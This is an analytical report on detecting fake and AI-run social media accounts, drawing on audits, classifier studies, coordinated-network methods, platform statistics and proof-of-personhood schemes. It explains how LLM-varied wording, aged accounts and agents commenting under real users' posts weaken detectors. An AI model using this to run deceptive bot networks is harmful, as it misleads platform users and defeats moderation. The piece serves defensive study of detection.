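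Platforms limit how many accounts one phone number, device or internet address can open, and they demand a CAPTCHA or a texted code when a registration looks unusual. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga tested these limits in autumn 2025. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports that Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended accounts that the team's software had opened. TikTok and YouTube let the software register without a CAPTCHA. X and Instagram usually demanded one, which made automatic registration harder but did not prevent it. The Russian network VKontakte accepts registrations only through its phone app, and the team could not automate those.

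The team registered four accounts by hand on each of the seven platforms, 28 in total, despite obstacles on some of them. Sign-up limits mainly make large numbers of accounts more expensive, and market prices only roughly reflect how strong those limits are. A VKontakte account cost about 72 euro cents and an Instagram account less than one cent, but TikTok accounts cost almost as much as Facebook accounts even though TikTok's barrier was weaker.

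After sign-up, a platform can keep recording which devices and internet addresses each account uses. If one phone logs in to 300 accounts, the platform can link them however well their posts are written. Meta found the prize scammers partly this way, though phone farms get around this method. A shared address is seldom enough to justify a ban, because a school may have a single address and mobile companies often put thousands of customers behind one. Outside researchers cannot see these records, so most published research relies on profiles, posts and public activity.

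### Judging accounts one at a time

A classifier is a program that learns from accounts already labelled as real or fake and then scores new ones. Researchers often report its AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen fake account gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared two classifiers on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. One used only the account's history and profile, such as its age, its follower count and whether the owner had filled in the profile, and scored 0.977. The other used the biography and a single post, and scored 0.830. Katyal then edited the bots' posts to make their use of links, hashtags and capital letters more like that of humans. In that test, the text classifier's score fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the history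 classifier's score barely changed.

The history classifier is stable by design because editing a post cannot change an account's age. Its high score may be due largely to the data. Nearly half of the human accounts had a verified badge, compared with about 1% of the bots, and the bots were on average 2.7 years younger. Telling new spam accounts from established public figures is easier than telling them from new users. Katyal also does not test stolen accounts or accounts left to age before use, and the 575,000 dormant accounts in Meta's report suggest that someone is stockpiling aged accounts.

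Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* that account data and network analysis don't catch sophisticated AI bots, but that closer analysis of the text might. They had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, giving each model a description of the user and, in half the conditions, similar past conversations. Detectors not trained on these imitations scored between 0.60 and 0.70 on single posts, while classifiers trained on them reached 0.96 or 0.97.

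On posts by real AI bots from Twitter that had accidentally revealed themselves, the new classifiers scored only about 0.72, compared with 0.54 to 0.62 for the older detectors. The drop suggests that the new classifiers had partly learned patterns specific to the two models that wrote the imitations. Averaging over many posts by one account should help, because each post adds a little evidence, but it doesn't help detect accounts that only like posts. Even a perfect detector of AI text would flag honest people who use a chatbot to polish their posts.

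Other classifiers use the order of an account's actions. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) compresses the list of actions like a file, because repetitive lists shrink more. According to the paper, AI-driven bots often act more regularly than people, posting or replying many times in short intervals.

### Judging accounts together

Some manipulation can't be detected by examining accounts one at a time. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. They choose a trace of behavior, such as the posts each account re-shares, and use it to measure how similar every pair of accounts is. Then they link only the most similar pairs and look for groups of connected accounts.

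The measure has to discount popular posts, since millions of strangers share the same viral video. One common method gives each post a weight and then compares the two accounts' lists:

weight = log₁₀(N / n)

similarity = Σ(a × b) / (√Σa² × √Σb²)

N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that shared the post. For each post, a is the post's weight if the first account shared it and 0 if not, and b is the equivalent for the second account.

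Suppose two accounts out of 10,000 each shared ten posts, eight of which they have in common. Only ten accounts shared each post, so every post has a weight of 3. The pair's similarity is (8 × 9)/(10 × 9), or 0.80. Another two accounts also have eight posts in common, but these are viral posts that 1,000 accounts each shared, so they have a weight of 1. Each account's other two posts are rare, with a weight of 3. This pair's similarity is 8/(8 + 2 × 9), or 0.31. Without the weights, both pairs would score 0.80.

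The formula fails to discount viral posts when all ten posts on each list are viral, because the weights cancel and the score returns to 0.80. The probability of a chance match separates rare posts from viral ones better. An independent account that shares each rare post with a chance of one in 1,000 would share all eight with a chance of 10⁻²⁴. For the viral posts the chance is 10⁻⁸, so a match would not be very surprising among the roughly 50 million pairs that 10,000 accounts form. Pacheco and colleagues suggest a test of this kind, in which software repeatedly shuffles who shared what to measure how much overlap arises by chance. In their own study, they ignored accounts with fewer than ten re-shares and kept the top 0.5% of links between accounts.

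They found groups that a bot detector would have missed. In two of the three cases where they could check, most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans. But coordinated accounts aren't necessarily deceptive. The largest group on one day in October 2018 was 404 accounts that posted identical sequences of hashtags through an app campaigning for gun control. The app posted for its users, many of whom were presumably real people who had signed up because they agreed with the campaign.

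### What varied AI text changes

Researchers rarely know which accounts on a real platform are coordinated, so they cannot tell how many a method misses. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) avoids this problem by adding invented campaigns to real data from 195 Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran. A language model wrote all the campaign posts, which were about fictional organisations or vague rumours, and surrounded them with ordinary posts. The table shows how well five methods separated campaign channels from real ones when each channel worded the message differently.

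| What the method compares | Effect of varied AI text | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Defeats it | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Similar words | Weakens it | 0.63 to 0.93 |
| Similar meaning | Little effect on busy campaigns, more on quiet ones | 1.00 for busy, 0.87 to 0.94 for quiet |
| Shared links | None, if the campaign promotes a link | 1.00 |
| Close timing | None, if the channels post together | 0.95 to 0.97 |

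Comparing meaning worked even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, because the software represents a sentence and its translation in nearly the same way. Links and timing do not depend on wording, although a campaign can change those too. Records that only a platform holds, such as devices and addresses, do not depend on wording either.

The scores overstate how well the method detects quiet campaigns. Among the ten channels ranked most suspicious, at most one on average belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, to catch eight of the ten campaign channels, the method also had to flag 16.6% of the 195 real channels, or about 32 false alarms.

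The method also raised false alarms more often for some groups of channels than for others. It flagged about 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Comparing channels by similar wording during the June 2025 war produced a different bias and flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. These percentages are rough because the groups are small. The likely cause is that some honest channels resemble one another because they repeat the same news agencies or official statements. A platform that tuned its detector to catch quiet campaigns could therefore penalise particular political communities.

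AI could also weaken these methods by changing what ordinary users write. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulated Telegram where a language model also ran the ordinary channels, and no method worked. The simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to each other in meaning as the real ones, so the campaign no longer stood out. Real users don't all write with the same model, but a platform gets closer to this situation as more of them let chatbots write for them. The false alarms also included ordinary channels that had picked up the campaign's message, so these methods can mistake people who have been persuaded for accomplices.

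Agents may also change how fake accounts connect to other users. For the NATO centre's report, the detection company Cyabra compared older fake accounts with recent ones. The older accounts mostly interacted with each other, while the newer ones wrote relevant comments under posts by journalists and influencers, and so had many links to real users. Cyabra judged that 22% of 3,622 profiles discussing the Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 were fake. That figure relies on the company's own software and analysts, so nobody outside it can say how accurate the figure is.

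### Removing accounts or ignoring their likes

Once a platform suspects an account, it can remove the account, or keep it and give its likes and shares less weight or none in the ranking. Suppose 100 accounts like a post, and the platform knows from experience that about 70% of accounts with their pattern are fake. If it removes them all, about 30 real people lose their accounts. If it multiplies each like by 0.3, the post gets credit for 30 likes, which is about the number that came from real people, and those people lose only part of their influence on the ranking.

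Discounting is gentler, but it has drawbacks. Users whose likes count for less will probably never find out and so cannot appeal, and new users' likes are likely to be discounted most because those users have the least history. Fake accounts can also still write to people, and a falsely inflated count can still impress anyone who sees it, as the experiments with false popularity found. Google nevertheless discounts most artificial links, and GitHub apparently does the same with most fake stars.

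Wrongful removal is harder on the individual. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in March 2026 a bug in a new spam filter on X wrongly flagged some accounts for about 12 hours. Users also complained that their appeals were instantly rejected, and one said that an account with 249,000 followers had been suspended for more than four months.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongly removed content at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram. A rate just under 0.1% would mean nearly 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion items. The share of removals that were wrong would be a more useful figure. False positives briefly more than doubled in late 2025 because of a bug. The published rate covers content but not accounts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, will for the first time examine how the company disables accounts.

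### Buying fake engagement as a test

Auditors who buy fake engagement know it is fake, so they can measure what a platform misses. In the latest NATO audit, the team published 126 posts on non-political subjects between September and November 2025 and paid ten sellers to promote them. The sellers delivered about 100,000 likes, comments, shares and views from 30,011 accounts the team could identify. On average, 76.5% of each order arrived within three days, compared with about 96% in 2024.

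| Platform | Speed of delivery | Accounts removed after five weeks | Engagement remaining after four weeks | Remaining in the 2024 audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | Slowest | 96% | 70% | 99% |
| X | Moderate | 82% | 43% | 62% |
| YouTube | Moderate | 55% | 56% | 79% |
| Bluesky | – | 55% | 100% | – |
| Facebook | Slow | 39% | 79% | 93% |
| Instagram | Fast | 22% | 84% | 99% |
| TikTok | Fast | 4% | 68% or 83% | nearly 100% |

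The report gives inconsistent figures for X and TikTok. Its summary says X removed about half of the fake accounts, but it later gives 82%, and only 82% matches the reported average of 50.4% across the seven platforms. For TikTok, a table gives 68% of engagement remaining, while the text gives 83%. The higher figure fits better with the report's description of TikTok as one of the weaker performers.

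Platforms that removed more of the sellers' accounts did not always remove more of the engagement those accounts had delivered. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts but left 70% of the engagement. Bluesky deleted more than half the accounts and left all of the engagement. TikTok closed hardly any accounts, yet at least 17% of the engagement disappeared, so it may have cancelled likes without banning the accounts that gave them. When a platform deletes an account but keeps its likes, the seller has to replace the account, but the customer keeps the likes they bought. Twitter made a similar mistake in Turkey, where its trends software kept counting deleted posts.

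The audit measures displayed counts, so it cannot show whether they moved a post up the ranking. A platform could leave fake likes visible but ignore them when ordering the feed, and it would then look worse in the audit than it should. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take slower delivery as a sign of better detection, but sellers may have slowed delivery for other reasons.

User reports led to few removals. The team reported a sample of the fake accounts, and five days later no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. VKontakte and X removed about 2%, though both had already deleted most of the fakes, so the reported accounts were probably the hardest for their software to detect. In an early edition of the audit, NATO StratCom COE found more than 95% of reported accounts still active after three weeks. TikTok removed the fake activity on posts that the team showed it directly but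 left similar activity on the others.

Advertisements were another weak point. The team bought ready-made advertising accounts, ran adverts and ordered fake comments on the adverts. The Instagram adverts received more than three times as many comments as the team ordered, while the Facebook adverts received almost none and the TikTok adverts received none.

These purchases came from the cheap end of the market. The sellers' accounts mostly pressed buttons or left comments as ordered, and nothing indicates that agents ran them. The team did automate its own publishing, using one model to write posts, others to make pictures and videos, and software to send them to every platform. Fake engagement reached the AI-made posts faster on X and Instagram and more slowly on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte, so the platforms did not respond consistently to AI content.

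### How AI-run accounts fared on X

The audit of X by Morosini and colleagues comes closer to testing agents, though detection was not its subject. Its headline refers to 1,120 accounts, but that was the number planned. X's verification checks stopped 294 at sign-up, leaving 826 in use. The median account was active on 12 of the study's 24 days, and three-quarters were active on at least ten. About 2% lasted three days or fewer. These figures don't separate suspensions from temporary locks or late starts, so they give only a rough idea of how many accounts X caught.

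In late 2024, X blocked about a quarter of the accounts at the outset, and most of the rest kept working long enough to be useful in a short campaign. They were also easy to overlook because they only read posts, liked them and followed other accounts. Accounts that published the same political message would have given X many more signs of manipulation to detect.

Each account alternated between X's recommended and chronological feeds to show what the recommendations amplify. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and were 39% more common in the recommended one. This increase appeared only for accounts with left-leaning characters, where it was 80%. Across all accounts, polarising posts were 32% more common in the recommended feed, and right-leaning posts were 23% more common. Left-leaning posts showed no reliable change overall, but they were 17% rarer in the recommended feeds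 of accounts with right-leaning characters.

An audit like this shows what a feed promotes but not why. Right-leaning posts could have gained from the ranking formula, from the users who were active after the election, or from organised promotion. The agents also did not behave like typical users. They opened the replies to 57% of the posts they saw, liked 6%, and followed only 13 authors in more than 240,000 decisions. X may have treated the frequent opening of replies as a preference for arguments. X has since rebuilt the feed, so the audit's percentages describe the earlier version.

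### What platforms say they catch

Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) says the company acted on 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimates that fakes made up about 4% of daily users in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. The account totals count removals over three months, probably including many accounts that never did anything, while the percentages estimate how many fakes were still in use on a typical day. If Facebook has about two billion daily users, 5% is 100 million accounts.

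The number of fake accounts a platform removes is a poor measure of the size of the problem. In a statement to British MPs, Meta (2026) reported quarterly totals ranging from 687 million to 1.4 billion within a year, and one spammer trying to register millions of accounts can change such a total. Meta also told the MPs that its software had found 99.9% of the fake accounts it acted on before any user reported them. This percentage covers only the accounts Meta caught, so it can't show how many the company missed.

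X provided even less evidence in August 2026, when it announced that it had found a network of 200,000 fake accounts, apparently Chinese. According to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*, about 200 of them had posted against AI data centres. X did not list the accounts or say what the other 99.9% were doing. The illustrations matched ones that OpenAI had traced in June to ChatGPT users who were probably in China, which gives some outside support for the small part X described, but the link between those 200 accounts and the rest depends on X's own claim.

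X gave more detail about the 42,000 chatbot accounts it removed in July. Its head of product said most of them posted AI commentary to build a following and attract paid promotion, according to Fernandez (2026) in *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live*. So the people behind them apparently wanted advertising money and had little interest in politics.

Meta claims that detection based on behaviour and technical traces works however convincing the AI content is. The Telegram experiment supports the principle, since some signals remain detectable when the text varies. How often detection succeeds in practice is much harder to know. In a hypothetical case with 100 crude networks and 20 run by agents, a platform that catches 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the others will find 92 networks, only two of them run by agents. It may conclude that agents are rare and its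 methods are working, even though agents run 18 of the 28 networks it missed.

The purchase audit does not have this gap, and Meta did poorly in it. Five weeks after the purchases, 61% of the fake accounts on Facebook and 78% of those on Instagram were still online. In Meta's defence, the audit excludes the many fake accounts that Meta stops earlier, because sellers can deliver only through accounts that have already survived its checks. Meta also says it prioritises fake accounts that seek to cause harm, so likes on a harmless test post may be a low priority. Even so, Meta's software left most ordinary bought accounts online for over a month, so it may not catch agents that behave more like people.

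### Proof of personhood and registered agents

Proof of personhood would replace some of this guesswork by limiting how many accounts each human can have. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already hold a credential, using documents, a meeting or a body measurement such as an iris scan. It then certifies a secret number stored on the person's phone. When the person joins a website, the phone computes

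pseudonym = H(secret, website)

H is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from some certified secret without revealing which one. If the same person tries to open a second account on the same site, the pseudonym is identical and the site can refuse. Each site receives a different pseudonym, so sites cannot use the pseudonyms to match their records.

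This supplies the authority that Douceur showed a large open network needs. It does not prove that the person writes the posts, since anyone can hand an account to an agent. People can also rent out their credentials, so fake accounts would still be possible, but much more expensive. If a credential rented for $20, a thousand accounts would cost $20,000, compared with about $100 for phone codes at 10 cents each.

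The main objection to these credentials is privacy. An issuer that scans irises holds data that people cannot change if it leaks, and a government that issues credentials might use them to identify its critics. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered Worldcoin, which scans irises to issue such credentials, to stop collecting data in the country. Supporters reply that the issuer need not learn where people use their credentials, and that competing issuers would stop any one of them from controlling access. This reply addresses tracking well but data collection less well, because somebody still has to check people's documents or scan their eyes.

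VKontakte requires advertisers to pass a government-run identity check, so the NATO team left the platform out of the advertising test. The check is evidently a real obstacle to fake advertisers, but in Russia it also lets the state see who is paying for a message. In its May 2026 statement to MPs, Meta asked for app stores to verify users' ages. An age check alone would not limit fake accounts, because one adult could pass it for any number of accounts.

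Registered identities let websites recognize agents that declare themselves. The operator publishes a cryptographic key and the agent signs each request with the matching private key, so the website can confirm who is responsible for the request. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, began accepting these signatures in 2025. A platform could use them to label agents, limit how fast they post or exclude their likes from the ranking. Registration also creates a privacy risk, because it records where people send their agents. A registry could reduce that risk by showing websites only a pseudonym and naming the owner after proven abuse, provided that users trust the registry.

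An operator who wants to deceive will not register, so a registration scheme catches nobody unless unregistered accounts have to show that a person is behind them. Limits must also apply to owners, not only to agents. On Moltbook, where every agent is registered, an owner with dozens of agents could still cast dozens of votes unless the site counted only one vote per owner.
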